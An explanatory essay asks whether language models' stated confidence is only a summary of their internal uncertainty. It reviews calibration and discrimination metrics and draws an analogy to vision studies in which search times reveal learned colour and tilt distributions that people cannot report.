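# Do language models' stated confidence and self-reports reveal only a summary of their uncertainty?

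## Distributions, summary statistics and two kinds of measurement

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations and choosing among them. They can also state how sure they are of an answer, as a percentage ("80% sure"), a category ("highly likely") or a hedging phrase ("I think"). Such a statement might convey everything relevant the model encodes about its possible answers, or it might be a summary that leaves out detail other measurements can recover.

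The question comes from the study of vision. In *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception*, Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2021) had people search through coloured shapes. The participants could judge the average and variability of the colours but not how the colours were distributed, although their search times followed that distribution. Whether language models' reports and behaviour differ in a similar way is an open question, and the answer may depend on the task.

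A stated confidence doesn't show how the remaining probability is distributed, which matters to anyone who acts on it. Suppose a chatbot gives the dose of a drug as 5 mg and adds that it is 80% sure. The other 20% might be on 6 mg or on 50 mg. The stated confidence is the same in both cases, but the doubt is dangerous only if the alternative is 50 mg.

Users disagree about what a confidence percentage means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is, but several participants switched readings within a single interview.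 In the same team's survey of 1,000 American users, 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice. Confident wording also has its own effect. Across the languages tested in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time.

### What a summary keeps and what it loses

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. For a continuous quantity, such as height or hue, the area under a density curve between two values is the probability that the quantity falls between them. The mean is the average outcome. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread in the same units as the quantity. Two distributions can have the same mean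 and variance but different shapes. One may be flat and the other bell-shaped, or one may have two peaks with a gap at the mean.

The mean and the variance are summary statistics, numbers computed from a distribution that usually discard some of its information. Whether the loss matters depends on what one wants to know. If someone tosses a coin 100 times, the number of heads contains all the information the tosses provide about the coin's bias, provided that the bias stayed constant and no toss influenced another. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. The count is not sufficient for judging whether the bias changed along the way, because the evidence for a change lies in the order of the tosses.

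Similarly, the mean and standard deviation completely determine a Gaussian, or bell curve, but they cannot distinguish it from a uniform distribution, which is flat between two limits, with the same mean and standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 6 just noticeable steps of hue, the value Hansmann-Roth and colleagues used for their colours. The uniform distribution then extends about 10.4 steps either side of the mean. At the mean, the Gaussian has a density of 0.067 and the uniform 0.048. Nine steps from the mean, the densities are 0.022 and 0.048. A value near the mean therefore slightly favours the Gaussian, and a value nine steps away favours the uniform by a little more than two to one.

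The evidence one draw gives for telling the two distributions apart is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their densities, measured in nats, and the evidence from independent draws adds up. A draw at the centre gives 0.32 nats in favour of the Gaussian, and a draw at 9 gives 0.80 nats in favour of the uniform. If the draws really are uniform, each gives an average of 0.18 nats in favour of the uniform, so an observer would need about 17 draws to reach 3 nats, enough to multiply the odds by 20.

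This idealised calculation assumes an observer who sees every value without error, knows exactly which two distributions are possible and uses all the information in the values. In the experiment, the researchers also cut off the Gaussian at two standard deviations, which changes the figures somewhat. Still, the calculation shows roughly how many items are needed. An observer who keeps more than the mean and the spread would find the shape hard to identify from a glance at three or four items and fairly easy to identify from a few dozen.

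### How a language model yields a distribution

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces often about the length of a short word. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes this as p(s | x) = ∏ p(sᵢ | s₍<i₎, x), where x is the question, s the answer and sᵢ its i-th token.

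The answer distribution is coarser than this because it adds together the probabilities of different strings that give the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. On an open question, the usual method is to ask many times and count the answers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, drew ten samples per question. With ten samples, the estimate moves in steps of 0.1, and an answer with a probability of 4% doesn't appear in about two runs out of three. Reading the probabilities directly also has drawbacks. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that most providers expose only the few most probable tokens, and that a distribution over 300 airports would take 300 to 900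 passes through the network. The result also depends on the prompt and on the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the samples are.

Named answers such as Paris and Toulouse can't be averaged, so a distribution over them has no mean. Its closest equivalent of variance is entropy, H = −∑ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. If a model gives its top answer 60% of the time and a single alternative the other 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits, about the same as for two equally likely answers. If ten alternatives are given 4% of the time each, the entropy is 2.30 bits, about the same as for five equally likely answers. "60% sure" describes both cases, but a user who wants to check the answer has one alternative to look up in the first and ten in the second.

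On a yes-or-no question, a single confidence figure gives the whole distribution, because 60% for "yes" leaves 40% for "no". When there are more possible answers, the figure doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among them. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a bare "75%" attached to the answer Paris with a sentence that gives the 75% and adds that the city could also be Toulouse or Marseille. It also formally defines when such a description keeps all the relevant information. Reporting entropy doesn't recover the lost information, because entropy is also a summary statistic and very different distributions can have the same entropy.

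A language model computes its token probabilities from hidden states. It processes text in layers, and at each layer and each position in the text, the hidden state is a vector, a long list of numbers that later layers use to compute the output. Researchers train probes to find out what these vectors contain. They collect hidden states for many questions, label each one with the quantity of interest (say, whether the model's answer was right), and fit a small model that predicts the label from the vector. A linear probe predicts the label using a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The researchers then test the probe on questions that were not used in training. Success on these questions shows that the information can be recovered from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. A powerful enough probe may also do part of the computation itself.

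### Asking, and measuring without asking

An explicit report is an answer to a direct question about a distribution or about one's own certainty. In a typical prompt, reproduced in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model receives a question and its own earlier answer, and must choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), without reasoning or explanation. Because this format allows only one choice out of ten, whatever the model encodes, the question itself may be the reason if the report is only a summary.

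According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also change a model's stated confidence in the same answer, sometimes by enough to reverse a decision that depends on a threshold.

An implicit measure estimates what a person, animal or model represents without asking about it. Search times are one example, and waiting times are another. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, mention that rats wait longer for a food reward after a decision that is more likely to be right, in a pattern that matches the confidence humans and monkeys report. For language models, implicit measures include token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, probes of hidden states, and decisions such as whether to answer.

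The two kinds of measurement overlap. In a method called P(true), the researcher asks the model directly whether its answer is true, but then ignores the reply and uses the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens "true" and "false". Every implicit measure depends on an assumption about how the model's behaviour relates to what it represents, and that assumption can be wrong.

### Three things called "internal uncertainty"

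Much confusion in this field arises because "a model's uncertainty" has several meanings. One is the spread of the model's answers to a question, a property of the whole answer distribution that entropy measures. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) bases its proposal for honest hedging on this meaning. Under that proposal, "I am confident" should indicate that the model would probably give the same answer again.

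Confidence can also mean the model's estimate of how likely one particular answer is to be right. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) uses a Gaussian example to distinguish this from spread. The variance describes the whole prediction, while the confidence in a particular value depends on how far that value is from the mean. The survey by Liu and colleagues notes that a model can have a wide spread over all answers and still have high confidence in one of them.

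When a question has many correct answers, a model's probability can be widely spread even though there is nothing to doubt. Asked to name an animal that lives in the desert, a well-informed model may spread its probability over camels, scorpions and many other correct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which uses this example, tested 16 methods of measuring uncertainty on five models. Every method gave higher uncertainty scores on questions of this kind, as if the models knew less. Conversely, a model that has absorbed a mistake may repeat it in every sample, so the spread is close to zero even though the answer is wrong.

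The remaining meaning concerns a distribution in the world, such as how often a loaded coin lands heads or how a population answers a survey question. A person can be quite certain that a fair die shows each face one time in six. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a target of 70% A and 30% B. The model returned A in all 200 calls when prompted for one draw per call, but returned 0.70 and 0.30 when prompted for a description. Its answers had no spread even though its description of the distribution was exact. The prompt had, however, supplied the figures for that description.

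This distinction matters for the comparison with vision. In the search experiment, observers had to learn the distribution of colours shown on a screen. Most studies of confidence in language models instead concern the spread of the model's own answers or the chance that an answer is right. A gap between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities is therefore not yet the same finding as the gap in human observers, even if in both cases the report seems to leave out much of what is represented.

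### Scoring a confidence signal

Researchers judge a confidence signal, stated or implicit, mainly by two properties. The first, calibration, is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. Of the answers given at 80% confidence, for example, four in five should be correct. A common score is the expected calibration error, for which zero is perfect. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

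Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues show why calibration does not guarantee it. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

The usual score for discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, three right answers might have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Confidences assigned at random give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

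In the factual question-answering studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct ones.

The scores can also rank the same signals differently in different settings. Terranova and colleagues compared token probabilities, repeated samples, stated percentages and hedging phrases in 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities had the best calibration and stated percentages the worst. In a smaller test with open-ended answers, hedging phrases converted into numbers had a lower calibration error (0.490) than the average token probability (0.537), though both errors were large. In free text, the average token probability partly reflects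 how fluent the wording is.

Calibration and AUROC each use only one confidence number per answer and whether that answer was right. So the two models that were "60% sure", one with a single alternative answer and the other with ten, could get the same scores on both.

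## How search times reveal the shape of a learned distribution

Recovering the shape of a distribution takes measurements at many points along it. Vision scientists get these by timing how long people take to find an object on a screen. Their method, feature distribution learning, uses how slowly people find targets that resemble earlier distractors (the items they had to ignore) to infer what distribution they have learned. Andrey Chetverikov, Gianluca Campana and Árni Kristjánsson introduced it in 2016 with tilted lines and applied it to colour in 2017. Participants only search for targets and answer no questions about the distribution.

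### From repeated distractors to a curve

*How does color distribution learning affect goal-directed visuomotor behavior?* (Entzmann, Ásgeirsson and Kristjánsson, 2025) used a typical version of the task. The screen shows 36 diamonds in a six-by-six grid. The target is the diamond whose colour differs most from the others, and the remaining 35 are distractors. The participant either looks at the target or presses a key to report which of its corners is missing. All colours come from a circle of 48 hues, each just noticeably different from the next.

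For three or four learning trials in a row, the computer draws the distractor colours from one distribution. This is either uniform, extending 12 steps either side of its mean, or a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 6 steps, cut off at the same limits. The target is always 18 to 24 steps from the mean. A test trial follows, on which the target may have a colour that the distractors had before, while the new distractors come from another part of the circle. Each block of learning and test trials has a new, randomly chosen mean. In earlier studies of this kind, no participant reported noticing the structure.

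People generally search faster when targets and distractors keep their features from one trial to the next, an effect called priming. They generally search more slowly when targets and distractors swap features, which is called the role-reversal effect. Hansmann-Roth, Chetverikov and Kristjánsson, in *Representing color and orientation ensembles* (2019), give the example of a blue target among red distractors. Switching to a red target slows search more than switching to a green one. Both switches remove the familiar blue target, so people must also have learned to pass over red.

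Feature distribution learning uses the size of the slowing as a measurement. Over hundreds of blocks, researchers place test targets at various distances from the old distractor mean and plot search time against distance. Suppose people pass over a colour more readily the more often it has been a distractor. In a uniform distribution, every colour within 12 steps of the mean is equally common, so search time should be flat across that range and fall only beyond it. In a Gaussian, the mean colour is the most common, so search time should be longest there and fall with every step away. To check, researchers usually fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and compare their slopes.

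The two distributions have the same mean and range but different variances. The standard deviation is 6.9 steps for the uniform distribution and 5.3 for the truncated Gaussian. Someone who had learned only the mean and variance would therefore also produce two different bell curves, one wider than the other, but not the flat stretch. Nine steps from the mean, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.9 has fallen to 43% of its peak, while the uniform distribution is still at its full height.

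### Orientation, colour and the speed of learning

In the original 2016 study, people searched for the oddly tilted line among 36, and the distribution of distractor tilts stayed the same for five to seven trials. *Rapid learning of visual ensembles* (Chetverikov, Campana and Kristjánsson, 2017) reports that after Gaussian distractors, search times fell steadily as the test target's tilt got further from the mean of the earlier distractors, while after uniform ones they stayed level and then fell. Skewed distributions gave lopsided curves. The team also considered two simpler explanations. The first was that a test target far from the old distractors tends to resemble recent targets, which could speed up search by itself, but the curves kept their shapes when the target's tilt varied at random. The second was that people had learned only which range of tilts to ignore, but distributions with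 the same range produced different curves.

*Rapid learning of visual ensembles* examines how many trials this takes. In the first experiment, ten people saw runs of one to eleven trials with distractor tilts spread uniformly over 60°, and each person completed about 2,700 trials in total. The second experiment, also with ten people, compared uniform and Gaussian distributions after runs of one or two trials and runs of six or seven. In the third, eleven people saw distractors from a two-peaked distribution, with tilts between 15° and 30° on either side of the mean and none in the gap. The table gives the slopes in milliseconds per degree, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

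| Distractor tilts | Slope before the breakpoint | Breakpoint | Slope after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, first experiment | 0.67 (−1.36 to 2.71) | 25.8° | −1.86 (−2.37 to −1.36) |
| Uniform, second experiment | 0.40 (−2.64 to 3.44) | 22.4° | −1.43 (−1.73 to −1.13) |
| Gaussian, second experiment | steady fall | none significant | steady fall |
| Two peaks, third experiment | 3.33 (−0.05 to 6.71) | 14.0° | −1.38 (−1.66 to −1.10) |

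The estimates of the flat slopes are imprecise. In the second experiment, the interval for the first slope includes the slope measured outside the range. The direct comparison is better evidence, because search times within the range fell more steeply after Gaussian distractors than after uniform ones (t = 2.30).

The length of the run did not affect whether the curve looked uniform or Gaussian, so one or two trials were enough to learn either shape. Two trials contain 70 distractors, and an ideal observer needs only about 17 draws to tell similar distributions apart with fair certainty. People took longer to learn that a distribution had two peaks. After one or two trials, they were as slow to find targets in the gap between the peaks as targets on the peaks, as if distractors had filled the gap. The difference was still not significant after three to seven trials, but after eight to eleven,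 people were slower to find targets on the peaks (p = 0.033).

The 2017 colour study, also with ten people, produced the same contrast between a level and a falling curve. Its breakpoint came at about 9 steps of hue, although the distractors extended to 12. The breakpoints for tilt also came well before the true edge at 30°. If people had learned exactly where the distractors stopped, search times would drop suddenly at the edge. The early, gradual fall suggests that they learn a blurred version of the distribution. Most of this work comes from Kristjánsson and his collaborators. A conference abstract, *Revisiting the dissociation of explicit and implicit ensemble representations*, describes another replication of the 2016 curve.

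### From search time back to probability

Reading a distribution off a curve assumes that search time rises whenever the represented probability rises. Chetverikov and Kristjánsson (2022), in *Probabilistic representations as building blocks for higher-level vision*, derive this relationship from a model of an observer who collects noisy samples at every location on the screen. For each location, the observer divides the probability that it holds the target by the probability that it holds a distractor, and responds when the ratio passes a threshold somewhere. If the target looks like something the observer expects of distractors, each sample adds less evidence and the observer needs more of them. The response time is then roughly

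RT ≈ C₁ / (C₀ − log p),

where p is the probability, learned on earlier trials, that a distractor has the target's feature, and C₀ and C₁ are constants. With C₀ set to zero for illustration, halving p from 0.08 to 0.04 shortens the search by 22%, and halving it again shortens it by a further 18%. Search times therefore preserve the order of the probabilities but not their proportions.

Under any such transformation, a flat stretch stays flat, two peaks remain two peaks, and a symmetric distribution gives a symmetric curve. Widths and the weight of the tails can change, so the curve doesn't show how spread out the learned distribution is in absolute terms. A limit on how slow people can get might flatten the top of a bell curve, but it would also do so after Gaussian distractors, where the curve falls without a detectable break.

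Chetverikov and Kristjánsson also simulated sensory adaptation, in which exposure to a stimulus changes how the visual system responds to later ones. In the simulation, search was fastest when the target matched the old distractors, which is the opposite of what happens in people.

### Pooled trials and small samples

Averaging is a harder problem. Each block has only one or two test trials, so researchers pool hundreds of blocks to get a curve. Someone who remembered just one random distractor from each block, and was slow to find targets that resembled it, would not represent a distribution on any block. But the remembered distractors would come from the distribution, so the average over many blocks would still show its shape, somewhat blurred.

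Chetverikov, Campana and Kristjánsson (2018), in *Probabilistic rejection templates in visual working memory*, tackled this problem by putting two targets in each display. Fifteen people took part, and the researchers excluded two from the analysis because they were very slow. In six or seven learning trials, the distractors' tilts formed two clusters, 20° to 30° on either side of the mean. On the test trials, a target could be at one of the two peaks, midway between them, or outside the range of the learned distractors, and participants reported each target as soon as they found it.

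The order of the reports distinguishes three hypotheses. Someone who has learned both peaks should find a target midway between them before a target on a peak. Someone who has learned only one peak should, on average, show no such advantage for the midway target. The peak target would be hard to find on the half of the blocks where it falls on the learned peak, but easier on the other half, where it falls on the unlearned peak, which is further from the learned peak than the midpoint is. Someone who has merged both peaks into a single bell curve should find the midway target last, because it is at the centre of the curve.

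The participants tended to report midway targets before peak targets (p = 0.044), and outside targets before either. They took longest to find both targets when both were on peaks. The team then compared three ideal-observer models, one for each hypothesis. The two-peak model fit the order of reports better than the merged model by 6.9 points and the single-peak model by 13.1 on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. A difference of 6 usually counts as strong evidence. The merged model could fit even the single-target times only with a bell 114° wide, which is almost flat over the 180° of possible tilts. In the two-peak model, each peak had a fitted width of 18°. The midpoint therefore had about three quarters of the density of a peak, although no distractor had appeared there.

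These results are evidence against people remembering only one peak, although the p-value for the order of reports is close to the threshold. They don't rule out people remembering a few items, because four distractors picked at random would include both peaks in seven out of eight blocks. To argue against that possibility, the authors cite experiments that varied the number of items and trials. Hansmann-Roth and colleagues (2019) summarise these experiments as showing that people learn a distribution robustly only if the displays contain a minimum number of items. Someone who used only three or four items from any display wouldn't need that minimum. How many items people do use is still an open question.

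Chetverikov and colleagues argue against the simpler proposal that people learn a rule, such as "everything between these two tilts is a distractor". They say such a rule would give a flat stretch after Gaussian distractors as well, and that people wouldn't need it because every display contains enough information to pick out the odd item.

### Conditions in which the shape appears

Looking at a distribution is not enough to learn it. Pascucci, Ceylan and Kristjánsson (2022), as described by Chetverikov and Kristjánsson, had people passively view arrays of lines from one distribution, with no odd line to find, and found no learning of the distribution. Learning also depends on whether a feature is relevant to the task. In a 2019 study by Hansmann-Roth and colleagues, ten people, two of them authors, searched among lines that varied in colour and tilt, only one of which distinguished the target.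 They learned the distribution of the relevant feature, though less well than when the other feature didn't vary, and learned little about the distribution of the irrelevant one.

People can also attach different distributions to different places. In experiments with 80 people in all, Chetverikov and Kristjánsson tilted the distractors in one half of the display an average of 20° clockwise of the overall mean, and those in the other half 20° anticlockwise. The search times gave averages of about 14° and 15° in the right directions, so each half shifted expectations for the other towards its own average by 5.5° on average. When colour instead of location distinguished the two sets, this shift grew to 16.3°, but the recovered averages still differed by 7.4°. The recovered distributions were also slightly lopsided (a skewness of −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to −0.02). A mean and a variance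 cannot express lopsidedness, and a monotonic transformation cannot create it from a symmetric distribution. But Chetverikov and Kristjánsson had expected the lopsidedness to depend on how well the two sets were separated, and it did not.

People press a key only after finding the target and judging which corner is missing, so key-press times alone can't show which step the learned distribution affects. Entzmann and colleagues therefore measured how long people took to begin the eye movement that reached the target. These times also differed between uniform and Gaussian distractors, so the learned distribution affects where people look, before they decide which key to press.

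The shape does not appear in every measure, though. In *Saccade endpoints reflect attentional templates in visual search*, Entzmann, Kristjánsson and Ásgeirsson (2025) kept the usual learning trials but simplified the test displays to four diamonds, three of them identical in colour. The 15 participants took 301 ms to start the eye movement when the target had an old distractor colour, compared with 223 ms when it did not, but the shape of the old distribution had no detectable effect. It did have an effect in a new group of 17 people, who saw six diamonds in more varied colours. Within the old range, the time to start the eye movement fell by 2.6 ms per step of hue after uniform distractors and by 6.7 ms after Gaussian ones. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit with and without an effect of shape, was 9,492 in favour of the effect. For key presses it was only 7.4, and even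 after Gaussian distractors, key-press times fell by just 4.3 ms per step inside the old range, compared with 13 ms outside it.

In the same experiments, the researchers recorded where the eyes landed. When two items are close together, people often look at a point between them. On a scale from 0 (the target) to 1 (the neighbouring distractor), the average landing point in the harder task was 0.87 if the target had an old distractor colour and 0.40 if it didn't. Landing points therefore depended strongly on the distance from the old mean, but they showed no sign of depending on the distribution's shape (a Bayes factor of 0.86, which favours neither side). Someone looking only at landing points might conclude that people had learned only an average, so one implicit measure can miss detail that another recovers from the same people. Entzmann and colleagues suggest that people may have learned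 as much in the easy task as in the hard one, but that easy displays gave them little reason to use it.

Blondé, Hansmann-Roth and colleagues (2025) found another kind of limit in *Learning of the mean, but not variance, of color distributions*. They made the distractor colours a clue to the target's location. With one set of colours, the target was on the left 80% of the time, and with another it was usually on the right. People became faster at finding targets on the likelier side when the two sets had different average colours, but there was no evidence of this when the sets had the same average and different variances. People can judge the variability of colours when asked, and their searches can reflect even finer detail, but here they showed no sign of using variability to predict where the target would be.

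Researchers have recently turned from distractors to targets. In *Generative modelling of continuous feature foraging reveals probabilistic representations of target distributions*, Magerl Fuller, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to click on many targets in a row, with colours drawn from a truncated Gaussian. The participants favoured the more probable colours. But every target distribution was bell-shaped, so a simple preference for colours near the mean would produce much the same pattern, and the study can't show that people learned the distribution's shape.

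### Whether perception represents probabilities

Most experiments on probabilistic perception use a stimulus with a single value, such as one tilted patch, so the only uncertainty comes from noise in the visual system. Chetverikov and Kristjánsson accept that the results of such experiments could be explained without detailed probability distributions, citing the philosopher Ned Block and the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev. Rahnev proposes that observers represent only the most likely stimulus and the strength of the evidence for it. The psychologist Anne Treisman had earlier suggested a summary of the mean, the variance and perhaps the range. Including the range makes a summary fit the search results better, because uniform and Gaussian distributions with the same range differ in variance, but the summary still leaves out skew and a second peak.

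In response, Chetverikov and Kristjánsson change the question from how unsure people are about one value to whether they represent how a feature varies within a stimulus, such as the reds of an apple. The search studies therefore concern a distribution in the world. A person could learn how common each colour had been and still see every diamond as having one definite colour, with no uncertainty. So even if people have learned the full distribution, the search results count only indirectly against Rahnev's proposal.

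The dispute also depends on what "probabilistic" means. Chetverikov and Kristjánsson use a broad definition, under which a representation is probabilistic if any internal variable used in a perceptual decision allows for uncertainty about its value. Chetverikov and colleagues had pointed out that all three of their models were probabilistic in some sense, and that even a rigid rule can be written as probabilities of one and zero. Under this definition, the disagreement is mainly about how much detail people retain, and the flat, skewed and two-peaked curves are evidence that they retain more than a mean and a variance.

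A stricter standard would require the brain to treat what it has stored as probabilities, for instance by combining it with new evidence according to Bayes' rule. Search times alone can't show this. Entzmann and colleagues describe the learning as a set of weights on a map of where to look next, with lower weights for colours that had been common among the distractors. Such weights would produce the same curves whether or not the brain treats them as probabilities. Recordings of brain activity might help settle this, but *Neural markers of probabilistic perception* (Lukashevich and Hansman-Roth, 2026) still describes the neural mechanisms that encode feature probabilities as unclear.

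## What observers can report about the same distribution

People asked directly about a set of tilted lines, coloured shapes or faces can usually judge its average and how much the items vary. According to Hansmann-Roth and colleagues' summary of earlier work, people could tell sets apart by mean and variance but not by skew or by kurtosis, which mainly measures how heavy a distribution's tails are.

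Dakin and Watt mixed two sets of tilted patches in one display and asked people which set had more patches (*The computation of orientation statistics from visual texture*, 1997). When one set is larger, the combined distribution of tilts is skewed, so people sensitive to skew could answer even if the two sets overlapped heavily. But people needed the sets to be further apart, apparently because they had to distinguish them first. Dakin and Watt concluded that the visual system probably does not encode the skew of a set of tilts. In *Color ensembles* (2020), people who judged skewed sets of hues mostly averaged them.

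The shape of a distribution can still affect what people report about its other properties. Iakovlev and Utochkin (2023), in *Ensemble averaging*, found that skew systematically biases people's judgments of the average tilt. An earlier study of motion found a similar bias towards the most common direction. People who can't report skew may therefore still use information that depends on it.

These experiments differed from the search studies in their displays, their tasks and the amount of practice people had. Hansmann-Roth and colleagues therefore tested both kinds of measure in one experiment.

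### One distribution and four tests

Eighteen students and staff at the University of Iceland took part, including two of the study's authors. They did three or four of the colour searches described earlier, with distractors drawn from the truncated Gaussian, and then a single test trial, which in the implicit condition was another search.

In the three explicit conditions, participants saw two sets of 36 diamonds side by side and chose the one that looked more like the sets they had just searched. One set always came from the learned distribution, and the other differed from it in a single property:

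- In the mean test, the average colour differed by up to 24 steps in either direction.
- In the standard deviation test, the other set had a standard deviation between 1 and 13 steps.
- In the shape test, the other set came from a uniform distribution or a mixture of uniform and Gaussian, with the same mean and standard deviation as the learned one.

The researchers asked for accuracy and gave no feedback on these choices. Eleven of the original participants took the shape test, along with seven new people who also did the implicit test.

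People succeeded on the mean and standard deviation tests but performed at chance on the shape test, even when the other set was fully uniform.

The search times followed a bell curve. Hansmann-Roth and colleagues compared several fitted curves by the Bayesian information criterion, and a half-Gaussian with adjustable width fit best. It had a 36-point advantage over a straight line, a 112-point advantage over a curve that stays flat within the distractor range and then falls, and a 165-point advantage over a half-Gaussian with the true standard deviation of 6. That last curve was too narrow, since the best-fitting width was 12.5 steps. A separate calculation that assumed no particular curve shape gave 9.2. The team attributes the extra width to internal noise.

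However, the learning distribution was always Gaussian. Someone who had learned only a mean and a spread would also produce a bell curve, so these search times alone can't show that people had learned more than a summary. The evidence for that comes from the earlier comparisons with uniform distractors. So the contrast over shape is between an explicit test in this experiment and implicit tests run mostly on other people.

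The shape test was also hard enough that participants could perform at chance even if they represented more than a mean and a variance. Each set had 36 items, more than the 17 or so draws an ideal observer needs, but studies of averaging suggest that people use only about the square root of the number of items, which here is six. Six exact draws from a uniform distribution give about 1.1 nats of evidence, or odds of three to one. If noise blurs each colour with a standard deviation of 5 steps, a level that fits people's performance in a later colour experiment, even an ideal observer who uses all the items in both sets would choose correctly only about two times in three. Participants also had to remember the learned distribution, which the ideal observer knows perfectly.

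### Three possible architectures

Hansmann-Roth and colleagues describe three ways in which the visual system could produce both sets of results.

In the *shared representation* account, the visual system stores a noisy version of the whole distribution and uses it for both search and explicit judgments. In the *derived summary* account, the noisy distribution still guides search, but explicit judgments are based only on summary statistics computed from it. In the *independent representations* account, the visual system separately encodes a detailed distribution of the colours for search and a summary for reports, perhaps based on a few sampled items.

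Failure on the shape test counts against a shared representation, unless the test was too hard. It can't distinguish a summary derived from the distribution from an independent representation, because reports would leave out the shape in either case. To separate these two possibilities, the researchers looked for shared noise. If explicit judgments depend on the distribution that guides search, people whose stored distribution is unusually blurred should do worse on both kinds of test. There is no reason to expect this if the two representations are independent.

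For the explicit tests, the researchers measured each person's uncertainty by how gradually the choices changed as the two sets became more different. For the implicit test, they used the width of the search-time curve. The table gives the correlations across the 18 people, with 95% intervals calculated from each correlation and the sample size.

| Tasks compared | Correlation of uncertainty | 95% interval | Bayes factor for a correlation |
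|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit mean and explicit standard deviation | 0.81 | 0.55 to 0.93 | 213.91 |
| Implicit and explicit mean | −0.17 | −0.59 to 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Implicit and explicit standard deviation | 0.004 | −0.46 to 0.47 | 0.5 |

The team also resampled each person's data 1,000 times to see how precise the uncertainty estimates were. Precision correlated at 0.79 between the two explicit tests, but at only 0.07 and −0.25 between the implicit test and each of the explicit ones. They concluded that the explicit tests share a bottleneck that doesn't affect search, and that the two kinds of measure probably reflect different representations.

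### Why the correlations barely decide the matter

The evidence is strong for a link between the two explicit tests but weak against a link between the explicit and implicit tests. A Bayes factor of 0.5 means the data are twice as likely if there is no correlation as if there is one. Hansmann-Roth and colleagues class values between 0.33 and 1 as anecdotal evidence, and all four comparisons between implicit and explicit measures fall in that range. With 18 people, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% interval of about ±0.47, so the data are compatible with a moderate positive correlation.

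Unreliable measures make correlations smaller still. Under the usual assumptions about measurement error, the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the explicit measure had a reliability of 0.8 and the implicit one 0.3, a perfect correlation would appear as 0.49, and a true correlation of 0.5 as 0.24. In *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes*, Vadillo, Malejka and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in contextual cueing, in which people find a target faster in layouts they have seen before, often without seeming to recognise them. They concluded that researchers should expect very low correlations between search performance and awareness even if the underlying relationship is perfect.

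The problem may be severe here because participants hardly differed on the implicit measure. The width of the curve averaged about 9.2 steps, and the reported test against the true value of 6 (t = 41.86) implies a between-person standard deviation of only about 0.3 steps. With so narrow a range, even a small error in each person's estimate would hide a relationship. Hansmann-Roth and colleagues mention these small differences and accept that a derived summary remains possible if computing it adds enough noise to hide the relationship.

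The correlation of 0.81 doesn't rule out a derived summary either. Both explicit tests required people to remember earlier displays, compare two new sets and choose one, and the researchers estimated uncertainty from both in the same way. Someone who remembered colour sets poorly or paid little attention to the choices would do badly on both. Such differences between people would produce a high correlation between the explicit tests whether or not those tests used the same stored distribution as search.

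The two kinds of measure also use the data differently. The shape of a search-time curve appears only after averaging over many trials, whereas an explicit choice is right or wrong on a single trial. *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition* (Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues, 2023) uses newborn babies to illustrate how comparing such measures can mislead. Boys and girls differ in average weight by about 100 g, which is easy to detect in a large sample. But individual weights have a standard deviation of about 400 g, so someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55% of the time. Comparing the clear average difference with the poor guesses might suggest that the scales contain information the guesser lacks, although both results come from the same weights.

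Meyen and colleagues propose a fairer comparison. They use the search time on each trial to guess whether its layout was old or new, and compare the accuracy of these guesses with that of people's explicit answers. When they reanalysed 20 studies of contextual cueing, they found little or no evidence that search times were more sensitive than explicit answers. Hansmann-Roth and colleagues had cited contextual cueing as a familiar case of people using information they can't report.

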